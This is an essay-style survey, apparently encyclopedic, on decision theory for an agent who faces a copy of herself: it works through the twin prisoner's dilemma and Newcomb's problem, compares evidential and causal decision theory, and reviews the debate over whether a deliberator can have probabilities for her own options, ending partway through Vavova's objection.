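# Probabilities for an agent's own options when a copy faces the same choice

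## Choosing at the same time as a copy of oneself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what her options will lead to. The usual rule is that she should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This rule is harder to apply when somebody who reasons much as she does faces the same choice elsewhere, because her act is then evidence about the other person's act but does not influence it. To compare her options, she seems to need probabilities that link the two acts, and perhaps also probabilities for her own act. Philosophers disagree about what these probabilities are, and some deny that she has them.

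The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against her twin. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason alike. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the payoffs below, in dollars, and treats each dollar as one unit of utility. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

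| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 | 0 / 1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | 1,001,000 / 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The payoffs come from the version of the dilemma in Lewis (1979), *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Each player sees a thousand dollars in a transparent box and may take it or leave it. Leaving it gives the other player a million. Defecting means taking the thousand, so the agent's total is a thousand if she takes hers, plus a million if the twin leaves the other thousand.

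Lewis built the game this way to bring out its likeness to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would leave the thousand, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take it. Lewis argues that the prediction need not come before the act, as long as the agent cannot influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as some process occurs whose result would justify one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. But another player who thinks as she does is already a more or less accurate replica of her in the same situation. So "a million if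 and only if the twin leaves the thousand" is a special case of the predictor's rule, and the twin game is two Newcomb problems side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this observation to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978 as well as to Lewis, who credits Nozick with the case of the twins.

The probabilities depend heavily on how closely the twin replicates the agent. An exact twin has the same deterministic decision process as the agent and receives the same inputs, so the two acts always match. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same answer to the same sum. The twin need not be made of the same material as the agent, and for Lewis a pattern of bits in a computer would serve as well as an atom-for-atom duplicate. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double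 in another half of the universe, who would have to throw a stone if Leslie threw one. A correlated twin is a much more ordinary figure, such as a sibling, a colleague with the same training, or a fellow prisoner with a similar cast of mind. Each one's act is evidence about the other's, but the two acts can differ.

### Four probabilities and a table

The agent's option probability, *a*, is the probability she gives, while deliberating, to her own cooperation. The twin probability, *t*, is her unconditional probability that the twin cooperates. The conditional twin probabilities are *p*, her probability that the twin cooperates given that she cooperates, and *q*, her probability that the twin cooperates given that she defects.

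If all four exist, they fit together in a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each of the four ways the game can end:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | *ap* | *a*(1 − *p*) | *a* |
| **Agent defects** | (1 − *a*)*q* | (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) | 1 − *a* |
| **Total** | *t* | 1 − *t* | 1 |

The first column shows that *t* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*. The twin probability *t* is therefore an average of *p* and *q*, weighted by *a*, the agent's probability that she will cooperate. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. If the agent thinks she is as likely to cooperate as not, *t* is 0.5. If she becomes 90 per cent confident that she will cooperate, and *p* and *q* stay the same, *t* rises to 0.74 solely because her opinion about her own act has changed.

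One can also read the table in the other direction, and the usual definition of conditional probability does so. The ratio formula defines the probability of one proposition given another as the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of the second:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

On this definition, the agent calculates *p* and *q* from the joint distribution. She divides the probability that both players cooperate by *a* to find *p*, and the probability that she alone defects by 1 − *a* to find *q*. Neither divisor can be zero, so if she is sure of what she will do, either *p* or *q* is undefined.

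### Two rules for ranking the options

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by expected value conditional on taking them. Each possible state of the world gets the probability it has given the option under review:

EU(option) = sum over states of P(state | option) × U(option and state).

In the twin game, the states are the twin's two acts. Cooperating brings 1,000,000 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1,000,000*p*. Defecting brings 1,001,000 with probability *q* and 1,000 with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected value is 1,000 + 1,000,000*q*. An agent who follows EDT therefore cooperates when *p* − *q* is greater than 0.001.

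This threshold is very low. If *p* is 0.51 and *q* is 0.49, the twin's choice is barely correlated with the agent's, yet cooperating has an expected payoff of 510,000 against 491,000 for defecting. Lewis states the same threshold in terms of reliability, which he defines as the average of the probability of a match given one option and the probability of a match given the other. He finds that EDT favours leaving the thousand once this average exceeds 0.5005. Here the average is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2, which exceeds 0.5005 exactly when *p* − *q* exceeds 0.001. Lewis concludes that the conflict needs no science fiction, since another person in the same predicament may well be reliable enough.

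The confidence in a match that EDT requires before it favours cooperation depends on the payoffs. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. The prisoner in the example is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is then 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent, so EDT favours silence. But with these jail terms, EDT favours silence only if her confidence in a match exceeds two thirds, and many real partners would not justify that much confidence.

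Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would cause. It weights the states outside the agent's influence by their unconditional probabilities:

EU(option) = sum over states of P(state) × U(option and state).

The agent can't influence what the twin does, so the probability *t* that the twin cooperates is the same for both options. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*t*. Defecting is worth 1,001,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*t* + 1,000. Defecting is therefore worth 1,000 more, whatever *t* is.

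*Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), written in May 1972, gave an early statement of the causal rule. The rule weights each outcome by the probability of a conditional of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen." When the act has no influence on the state, the probability of the conditional equals the probability of the state, which is why *t* appears in both rows. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later gave versions without such conditionals, which instead divide the possibilities by how things beyond the agent's control might be. All these versions give the same sums for the twin game.

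Stalnaker rejected *p* and *q* as weights because a difference between them may reflect evidence alone. An agent who cooperates because cooperating is a good sign changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same, and Stalnaker thought that "only an ostrich" would see a reason in that. The textbook adds an argument about a friend who, in Newcomb's problem, has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice before hearing it. A friend who has watched the twin choose would likewise tell the agent to defect, whatever the twin had done.

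Those who cooperate point out that, against a close copy, cooperators nearly always go home with a million and defectors with a thousand. Causal theorists accept this but deny that it counts against their view. In the textbook's example, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket would not make anyone rich. Likewise, the one-boxers who found a million were lucky to have a better pair of options. They could choose between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Neither side has given way in fifty years. In the algebra, they disagree about whether to replace both *p* and *q* with *t*, which turns the evidential sums into the causal ones.

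In this game, CDT's recommendation does not depend on what the agent expects herself to do, because defecting is better whatever the twin does. That changes if a lone defector receives 900,000 instead of 1,001,000. Cooperating is then the better reply to a cooperator and defecting the better reply to a defector, so CDT recommends cooperating if *t*, the probability that the twin cooperates, is above roughly 0.01, and defecting if it is below. But *t* is an average weighted by *a*, the agent's probability that she will cooperate, so the recommendation now depends on what she expects herself to do, and with an exact twin it depends only on that.

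### When the twin is exact

An exact twin never does what the agent does not do. The two cells of the joint distribution in which the acts differ therefore hold zero, the cell for joint cooperation holds *a*, and the cell for joint defection holds 1 − *a*. The twin probability *t* equals *a*. By the ratio formula,

*p* = *a* / *a* = 1, and *q* = 0 / (1 − *a*) = 0,

for every *a* strictly between 0 and 1. It makes no difference whether the agent thinks her cooperating almost certain or very unlikely. EDT gives cooperating a value of 1,000,000 and defecting a value of 1,000 in either case, which is the largest gap the payoffs allow between two matching acts.

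At *a* = 1, the formula for *q* becomes zero divided by zero, so *q* is undefined. The change is abrupt, since *q* is still 0 when *a* is 0.999999. The same happens to *p* at *a* = 0. The problem remains when a twin's choice is only correlated with the agent's, because the formula for *q* still has a denominator of 1 − *a*.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that she will take one box, she cannot condition on taking two, so she evaluates only one option and takes it. Likewise, if she is certain that she will take two, she takes two. They cite Wolfgang Spohn (1977) for the general point that such extreme opinions can make an evidential agent do anything at all. Similarly, an agent in the twin game who is sure that she will defect evaluates only defecting. She defects, as she predicted, and gets her thousand, but the payoffs did not influence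 her choice.

An agent's own reasoning pushes her towards certainty about her act, which weakens the possible reply that no sensible agent is ever quite certain of it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark of a causal agent that anyone able to follow her argument for two-boxing can see that she will two-box, and that includes the agent herself. Likewise, an evidential agent who can follow her own argument for cooperating should raise *a* towards 1. If she stops short of 1, *q* is still 0 and her comparison still holds, but if she knows her own decision process completely, it is hard to say what would stop her.

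CDT can still calculate expected values at *a* = 1, because it doesn't use *q*. The exact twin case shows a different oddity in CDT. An agent with *a* = 0.5 values defecting at 501,000. This average gives the payoff for defecting alone a weight of one half, although she is certain that neither player will defect alone. The causal theorist can answer that *t* is her probability that the twin cooperates, not her probability of being a lone defector, and that the calculation measures what her defecting would add to whatever the twin does. Lewis accepts the consequence and would defect however certain the players were of deciding alike.

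So the two rules require different numbers, and neither provides them. The ratio formula derives *p* and *q* from the joint distribution, whose row totals are *a* and 1 − *a*. The first question is therefore whether *a* exists. According to the no-probability thesis, it does not, because a deliberating agent cannot rationally have probabilities for her current options. Anyone who accepts this thesis and still wants to use *p* and *q* has to get them another way.

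Those who allow the agent an *a* must also say where *p* and *q* come from. She might take them from a record of how similar pairs have chosen, from her knowledge that the twin runs the same process, or from an onlooker who has no choice to make. She might also stipulate them for this one decision. These sources need not agree. A record covers people who decided in all sorts of ways, while the agent is weighing an act that she takes to be up to her.

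Suppose she is going to cooperate and her twin is exact. Then *q* concerns a case in which she defects, which never happens and, given her decision process and its inputs, could not have happened. If we treat conditional probability as basic, *q* can have a value even when *a* is 1, but this doesn't settle what the value should be. She was right to cooperate if *q* is 0, because the twin would have defected with her, but if *q* is 1, the twin would have cooperated anyway and she has passed up a thousand dollars.

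## The view that a deliberator has no probabilities for her options

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that an adequate decision model contains no subjective probabilities, explicit or implicit, for the acts the agent is choosing between, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. This principle, which he proposed for judging the several mathematical models of decision he was comparing, rules out *a*. He expected little resistance because he thought almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things that one controls and can do as one pleases.

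Spohn uses "act" to mean something that the agent controls completely in the model. Walking across town is an act if the model leaves out everything that might stop her on the way. If the model includes each step separately, she can have a probability for arriving given that she has taken certain steps, and arriving is then no longer an act.

Isaac Levi reached a similar view, which philosophers know by the slogan he coined, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi (2007) defended it against Wlodek Rabinowicz's criticisms in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

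### A weak thesis and a strong one

The view that a deliberator has no probabilities for her options has a weak and a strong version, which *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes. On the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, the no-probability thesis proper, she gives them no probabilities at all. Being 70 per cent confident that she will cooperate is therefore compatible with the weak thesis but not with the strong one.

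In the twin game, an agent who has a joint distribution and obeys the weak thesis always has both *p* and *q*, since her *a* is never 0 or 1. Under the strong thesis, she has no *a* from which to calculate them.

Levi holds both theses but words the weak one differently, because an event with probability 0 is not always impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the frequency of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to do so. Levi therefore requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, which means that nothing she fully believes rules it out. She may still be certain that she will take one of the options on her list.

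Players who are exactly alike give a reason to care about the weak thesis in particular. Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, reconsidered the argument that rational and identical players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play once. He thinks that the argument, whether or not it succeeds, points to a possible inconsistency in the usual formal accounts of knowledge and decision. He advises anyone who formalises choice and rationality not to assume that the agent knows her own choice. This advice concerns only knowledge, so it allows an agent to be 70 per cent confident that she will cooperate. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, bases such restrictions on a more general principle that forbids cycles in choice. He proposes it by analogy with the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to deal with the logical paradoxes,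 and he derives Levi's and Spohn's rules about self-prediction from it.

Both theses concern the choice the agent is making now. Spohn considers the objection that people do speak of probabilities for their own acts. He might say, for example, that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this remark to be about the situations he expects to face: it is unlikely that the temperature will rise above 20 degrees, that someone will offer him a thousand marks to wear shorts, or that shorts will suddenly become fashionable winter wear. Once he has to decide whether to put them on, the remark is out of place. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, likewise argues that the principle is better understood as covering acts the agent can perform now than acts that will only become available later. Levi, unlike Spohn in 1977, lets the agent predict her own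 future choices as she predicts other people's. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn later accepted this.

### Probabilities that do no work

The first of Spohn's two arguments is that an agent's probabilities for her options play no role in her decision. How much she likes an act depends on what she believes would result from it and how much she likes those results, not on the act's probability. She chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". Spohn adds that decision theorists attribute probabilities and utilities to people to capture the dispositions that show in their choices and preferences. He sees no sense in attributing option probabilities to a person, because nobody could work them out from her choices or preferences.

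The evidential sums for the twin game support this. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, cooperating is worth 800,000 and defecting 201,000, whether the agent thinks she is almost sure to cooperate or very unlikely to. But the causal sums use *t*, which varies with *a*, and in the game where a lone defector receives only 900,000, the recommendation also varies with *a*. So a causal theorist need not accept that *a* makes no difference. Spohn's only possible reply is to extend his ban to events that depend on the act, which he does, and this would include the twin's choice.

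Rabinowicz replies that a useless probability may still be harmless. Suppose that yesterday an agent had good evidence that she would cooperate today, and estimated the probability at 0.9. Today she still has the evidence and remembers how she reached the estimate. Starting to deliberate gives her no information that undermines it, so it is hard to see why she should give it up. On behalf of his opponents, Rabinowicz suggests that the mind has separate parts for estimating and for choosing, so that the agent would keep her estimate but choose without consulting it. The philosopher Howard Sobel told him that this was common sense in fashionable terminology. Sobel remarked that if someone interrupts our deliberations to ask what we will do, we can turn to that question and find that we already have an opinion. This version of the thesis is easier to believe than the original, but it concedes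 that the agent has a probability for her act, and Rabinowicz still sees no need to keep it from the part of her that chooses.

He also thinks that option probabilities can be useful. An agent who finds an option unattractive at first sight and thinks she is unlikely to take it can sensibly spend less time considering it. Option probabilities may also help to explain how an agent's inclinations shift as she deliberates, which is their defenders' main use for them. Spohn answered in correspondence that these uses belong to a theory of the process of deliberation, and that decision theory is entirely inadequate for that purpose. If Spohn is right, the idleness argument is much narrower than the slogan, because it shows only that a rule for ranking options doesn't need *a*, and the person who uses the rule may still have such a probability.

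### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's second argument starts from the usual way of measuring subjective probabilities, with bets. An agent who bets on an event pays a price in advance and receives a stake if the event happens. The bet is fair for her if she would as readily buy it as sell it. Her betting rate is the price of a fair bet divided by the stake. If 90 is a fair price for her for a bet with a stake of 200, her betting rate is 0.45, and on this approach that is her probability for the event.

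Spohn observes that the odds do not matter when an agent bets on her own acts. If she can gain enough from the bet to make the act her favourite, she will take the bet and perform the act, and if she can't, she will refuse.

Suppose option A is worth 10 units of utility to an agent and option B is worth 8, so that without bets she would choose A. Someone offers her a bet on A with a stake of 5. If she buys it at price *C* and does A, she ends up with 15 − *C*, which is at least 10 if *C* is at most 5. She will therefore pay up to 5, and her betting rate on A is 1. Now suppose the bet is on B instead, with the same stake. If she buys it and does B, she ends up with 13 − *C*, which is at least 10 if *C* is at most 3. She will therefore pay up to 3, and her betting rate on B is 0.6. In each case she buys the bet and then acts to win it.

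| Bet on offer | Stake | Value of buying the bet and winning it | Highest price she will pay | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 5 | 15 − *C* | 5 | 1 |
| On B | 5 | 13 − *C* | 3 | 0.6 |
| On B | 20 | 28 − *C* | 18 | 0.9 |

She will do exactly one of the two acts, so her probabilities for them should add up to 1. With a stake of 5, the implied rates add up to 1.6. When the stake on B rises to 20, the rate on B rises to 0.9, although the agent has learnt nothing new about herself. For any stake *S* of at least 2, the rate on B is 1 − 2/*S*, because she demands compensation for the 2 units she gives up by not doing A. A bookmaker can therefore obtain any rate from 0 to just under 1 by choosing the stake. The rates measure how much she prefers A and how large the stake is.

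If a person's rates add up to more than 1, a bookmaker can normally exploit her by selling her bets that together lose money whatever happens. This agent cannot be exploited that way, because each price in the table is for a bet offered by itself. She would not pay 8 for both bets, each with a stake of 5, since together they return 5 whatever she does. The problem is that no fair bet exists. With a fair bet, the highest price at which she would buy is the same as the lowest price at which she would sell. She will pay as much as 5 for the bet on A, but she will also sell it for as little as 2, because she can then do B, which is worth 8, and keep the 2 without having to pay out.

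Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's 1926 definition of degrees of belief. Ramsey's agent accepts or declines gambles on various propositions, and the pattern of her choices reveals how strongly she believes each one. Liu and Price compare the gambles to a bank of switches that she is free to set on or off. Adding a gamble on whether she will accept some other gamble only attaches a further reward to one of the switch settings. Her confidence that she will accept the other gamble does not affect the expected values of the combinations now open to her, so her choice among them cannot reveal it. Ramsey seems to have seen this himself, since he wrote in 1929 that an agent's own act is something she can make true or false, and that its truth is not an intellectual problem for her.

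Rabinowicz finds a gap in Spohn's argument. An agent who pays 3 for the bet on B must be sure that she will go on to do B. Control over whether she does B isn't enough, because she may keep her money if she doubts that she will decide to do it. To be sure that she will do B, she must be certain that she will choose rationally. But if she is certain of that and can work out which option is rational, she is certain of what she will do, which is incompatible with the weak thesis. Spohn would therefore have to give up the weak thesis to defend the strong one in this way.

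Rabinowicz then repairs the argument by assuming only that the agent thinks she would probably do B after betting on it. The offer of a generous bet on B then raises the probability that she will do B. But her betting rate is supposed to be a disposition she has before anyone offers her a bet, so it can't measure a probability that the offer changes.

This version also seems to rule out probabilities for her future acts, because a bet today on what she will do next week would give her a motive next week. One could avoid this result by supposing that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it. But if she decides on the bet and the act at the same moment, she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz accepts that she therefore has no betting rates for her current options.

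He denies that this means a deliberator has no probabilities for her options. A probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and betting is only one way people act on their beliefs. Bets can be a misleading guide to an agent's beliefs even about events she doesn't control, since the person offering the bet may seem to know something she doesn't, but nobody concludes from this that she has no opinion about the event.

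Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that would not disturb the agent's motives. The agent agrees to a bet at a fixed price and stake without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it, and without even a rough probability for either. Suppose her probability for A is 0.7 and the stake is 10. At a price of 7, her expected gain is zero whether she buys or sells. At a price of 6, she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell, and at a price of 8, she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy. A cautious agent who judges each arrangement by its worst expected result will therefore agree only at 7, and the ratio of price to stake, 7/10, equals her probability.

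As Rabinowicz concedes, such complete uncertainty about which side of the bet one will be on is rare, and other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's, lead to different choices. The calculation also assumes that the agent has a probability of 0.7 for her option, so it will not persuade anyone who denies that she could have such a probability. It does answer the claim that an option probability could not be connected with betting at all.

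### Levi's argument from feasible options

Levi combines the betting argument with a condition that an option must meet to be available.

1. An option is feasible for an agent only if she regards her taking it as a serious possibility.
2. If she has probabilities for her options, and these fix her betting rates, then she is certain that she will take an option that is rationally admissible, meaning one that survives her principles of choice.
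3. An inadmissible option is then not a serious possibility for her, and so it is not feasible.
4. Her principles of choice therefore never rule out anything that was feasible in the first place.
5. Principles of choice ought sometimes to rule out a feasible option, so she should not have such probabilities.

The second step uses the same calculation as before. The agent who values A at 10 and B at 8 will pay 5 for a bet with a stake of 5 on her doing A. Levi stresses that she will pay exactly the stake, not slightly less, so if her betting rate is her probability, she must be absolutely certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, A is then her only option. Having a single option is not contradictory, but if this happened in every decision, a theory of rational choice would have no choices to apply to.

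Rabinowicz grants the first step for the sake of argument but doubts it. Someone may be sure that she won't do a thing only because she is sure that she won't think about it, while believing that she might well do it if she thought about it. He mainly attacks the second step. The agent's willingness to pay 5 shows that she would accept the package of making the bet and doing A, not that she would accept the bet on its own. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who would happily change lanes and accelerate, but would be foolish to accelerate if he had any doubt about whether he would change lanes. Similarly, an agent who has any doubt about whether she will do A has no reason to pay the full stake for a bet that can at best return her money.

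Levi replies that the agent cannot have such doubt. Making the bet and doing A is one of her options, and to regard something as an option is to be certain that one will carry it out if one chooses it. If we consider the bet on its own, we must imagine that she can accept or refuse it but has no control over whether she does A. In that case she may well have a probability for A, since she is no longer deliberating about whether to do it.

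Rabinowicz also points out that the argument seems to go wrong when two options are equally good, since it would give each a probability of 1. Levi answers that no rational agent would pay the full stake for bets on both, and that equal preference fixes only the price of a bet that she will take one or the other. But Rabinowicz's agent may buy only one of the bets. If A and B are each worth 10, she can pay 5 for a bet on either with a stake of 5, take that option and win the 5 back, so she loses nothing. The objection therefore stands, but it is an objection to identifying probabilities with betting rates, which Levi assumes only to see what would follow.

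Levi explicitly acknowledges how much depends on that assumption. He does not claim that an agent who has probabilities for her options is incoherent, since she might have probabilities that play no part in her bets or her calculations of expected value. Those would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. An opponent can therefore respond by separating option probabilities from betting rates, as Rabinowicz does. The question is then again whether an idle probability is objectionable, which the condition on feasible options does not settle.

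### Looking through the question

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend the thesis without relying on bets. (DARC stands for "deliberation annihilates reflexive credences", the critic Alan Hájek's name for the thesis.) They start from a feature of self-knowledge that Roy Edgley called transparency and that Richard Moran later analysed. If somebody asks a woman whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she searches her memory for evidence about her past state of mind. If somebody asks whether she believes that it is raining now, she answers the question about her belief by considering whether it is raining.

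Moran says the same of action. A person ordinarily answers what she is going to do by considering what she has most reason to do, and she learns what she will do by deciding. If she viewed herself from outside, or asked at another time, she could instead collect evidence about how she will probably behave, as she would for anyone else. Liu and Price hold that while she is deliberating, knowing what she will do by deciding displaces knowing it from evidence.

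Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His first answer commits him to eating the toast, or at least paying for it, while his second is only a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question now seems pointless. Liu and Price consider several practical reasons why. The guest may be unable to think about both questions at once, an answer to the first may make the second trivial, or his expectation may be changing too fast to report. On Moran's view, the deeper reason is that a person who is making up his mind can hear the second question only as a repetition of the first.

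Liu and Price also answer the complaint, which Rabinowicz and Hájek both make, that the agent's probabilities would have to vanish when she starts to deliberate and reappear when she stops. Suppose that until lunch Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler was the murderer. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time it would be misleading to report that she is still 75 per cent confident, but she has not yet arrived at another figure. Anyone who takes time to revise her beliefs has such gaps, and for Liu and Price deliberation is also a kind of revision. The comparison makes the gaps look much less strange. By itself, though, it would support only a thesis about slow thinkers, since a faster Marple would have a shorter gap, so Liu and Price need transparency as well.

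An agent could carry a phone with an assistant that forecasts her choices from her past behaviour while she deliberates. Liu and Price reply that the assistant is not part of the agent, because it does not share responsibility for what she decides. They also allow that she may remember an estimate from before she began deliberating, and that someone might still call it her credence, or degree of belief. In their view, it no longer functions as a credence normally does. So their thesis holds when "agent" means the one who takes responsibility for the choice and "credence" means a degree of belief that rests on evidence in the ordinary way. They agree that it is false on looser meanings of these words.

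For this reason, Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about terms. James Joyce holds that deliberating agents do have beliefs about what they will do. He counts an intention as partly a self-fulfilling belief, so for him forming an intention to cooperate already involves predicting that one will. Levi uses "prediction" only for opinions that rest on independent evidence. Liu and Price point out that Joyce and Levi agree that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument, and that neither thinks a deliberator has to fit her opinion about her act to her earlier evidence about it.

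This diagnosis explains much of the disagreement, but the choice of terms sometimes matters. If the strength of an agent's intention counts as a probability, she can use it as her *a* and work out *t* for a causal calculation; otherwise she has no *a* to use. In the game where a lone defector receives 900,000, this could determine whether she gets a causal recommendation at all.

### Conditional probabilities without option probabilities

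The strong thesis rules out unconditional probabilities for acts but allows the probability of a result given an act. Spohn favours a model of Peter Fishburn's that has a separate set of probabilities for each option and none for the options themselves. In the twin game, the agent would have *p* and *q* but no *a*. Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory of 1965 did not allow this, because it gave a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's acts. Rabinowicz suggests that an evidential theorist can leave the probabilities of acts undefined, provided that some complete assignment would agree with the probabilities the agent does have. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, any *a* between 0 and 1 would complete the assignment, so she meets this condition without choosing one.

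Game theorists have more to revise, because they often assume that the players have common knowledge that they are all rational. A player who knows that she is rational and can work out what rational players do then knows what she will do. In his argument for correlated equilibrium, a solution concept for games, Robert Aumann also assumes that all players have the same prior probabilities over every combination of acts, including their own. Levi considers it an important result that both assumptions must be abandoned. Rabinowicz replies that most of game theory needs only the weaker assumption that each player believes everyone else is rational, believes that everyone else believes the same about the other players, and so on. But he does not know how to replace the common priors.

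Levi draws a more drastic conclusion about Newcomb's problem. Descriptions of the problem often give the predictor's reliability as the probability that the agent takes one box given that the predictor predicted it. To choose by expected value, she needs the probability of the prediction given her act. The same can happen with a twin. Suppose the agent knows only that her probability of cooperating is 0.9 if her twin cooperates and 0.1 if her twin defects. If *t* is 0.5, *p* is 0.9, but if *t* is 0.1, *p* is only 0.5. She therefore cannot find *p* without *t*, and *t* also gives her a value for *a*, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Levi concludes that such predicaments are not proper decision problems. His objection does not apply to an agent who starts with *p* and *q*.

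Her other beliefs can still fix a probability for her own act, however. Rabinowicz notes that conditional probabilities in both directions are usually enough to determine the unconditional ones. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, and the agent also gives her own cooperation a probability of 0.8 if the twin cooperates and 0.2 if the twin defects, then *a* and *t* must both be 0.5. To keep the strong thesis, she has to withhold some of her opinions about how her act depends on the twin's, even though the two players are in the same position. With an exact twin, she can be certain of a match in both directions, because the equations then require only that *a* equals *t*, which any value between 0 and 1 would satisfy.

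## The view that option probabilities exist and change during deliberation

A deliberating agent is uncertain what she will do, and probability is the usual way to represent uncertainty. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, therefore thinks that anyone who denies that she has probabilities for her options needs a good argument.

He points to comparisons that people make while still deciding. A diner choosing a drink can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that she is very unlikely to order petrol. Someone who has spent weeks choosing between jobs at two universities will naturally think she is more likely to take one of them if its dean raises the salary by 10,000 dollars, even though she has not made up her mind. A defender of the no-probability thesis can answer that the raise makes the job more attractive to her, not more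 probable. The defender can give the same answer to most such comparisons, so they mainly show that the thesis sounds odd.

A case about identity is harder to answer. Suppose an agent knows a great deal about someone's options, values and habits, and so is 70 per cent confident that this person will cooperate. She then learns that she is that person. If the thesis is right, she must now give up her estimate, although she has only gained information. In another version, she knows that she is one of two people and assigns a probability of 0.999 to being the first. To be sure of obeying the thesis, she must have no probabilities for either person's choice, since she might be either. Hájek also mentions a twin whom the agent expects to choose as she does. A probability for the twin's act would give her one for her own, so under the thesis she could have neither.

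The thesis also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. A diner who gives red wine a probability of one half in the afternoon, and knows she will be deliberating at seven, expects to have no probability then. But Liu and Price's Miss Marple, who has no settled opinion while she works out what a clue means, would also violate the principle if she foresaw this. The conflict may therefore show only that the principle suits people who revise their opinions instantly.

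Another argument for the thesis is that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else. She knows her past choices, which onlookers may also know, and she can notice slight inclinations that nobody else can detect. It would be strange if onlookers could have probabilities for her act while she, with better evidence, could not.

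Levi's argument from feasible options requires the agent to be certain that she will choose rationally. Hájek thinks that a rational person should have some doubt about this, because her evidence that she is rational is never conclusive. Even if she has no doubt, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she deliberates to find out. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once. But such an agent does not deliberate, so the slogan would have to be that rationality crowds out deliberation. The second objection is strong because it allows Levi's agent to be certain of her rationality while still regarding several options as serious possibilities.

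### What option probabilities are for

Hájek considers Spohn's claim that option probabilities play no role in a decision one of the most interesting arguments on the other side. Like Rabinowicz, he first answers that a probability can exist without playing such a role, and he quotes an argument by Edward Elliott about utilities. In a standard decision model, the agent cannot influence which state of the world obtains, so how much she would like each state plays no part in her choice, but it does not follow that she has no preferences about states such as the weather.

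Hájek then lists theories that use option probabilities. EDT uses them if the ratio formula defines *p* and *q*. But Hájek has long argued against that definition and prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so he cannot rely much on this example. CDT is a better example, because a causal agent with a twin needs *a* to calculate *t*.

Game theorists also use such probabilities. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, every player allows for a tiny probability that any player's hand, including her own, will slip. Levi and Spohn could accept a probability for her own slip, because she does not choose to slip. Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation is a much more serious challenge to them, because its agent deliberates by repeatedly revising the probabilities of her own options.

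### Vavova's objection

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova grants that Hájek has undermined many of the arguments for the thesis, but complains that he never considers its most plausible version or the problem that motivates it. Her main case, taken from Berislav Marušić, is a woman thinking of running a marathon, which would require months of training, who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. She would go against her evidence if she believed that she will keep this one, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. People face the same difficulty when they marry or give up smoking, as do women who consider a career in philosophy, where by one estimate women hold 16.6 per cent of full-time posts.

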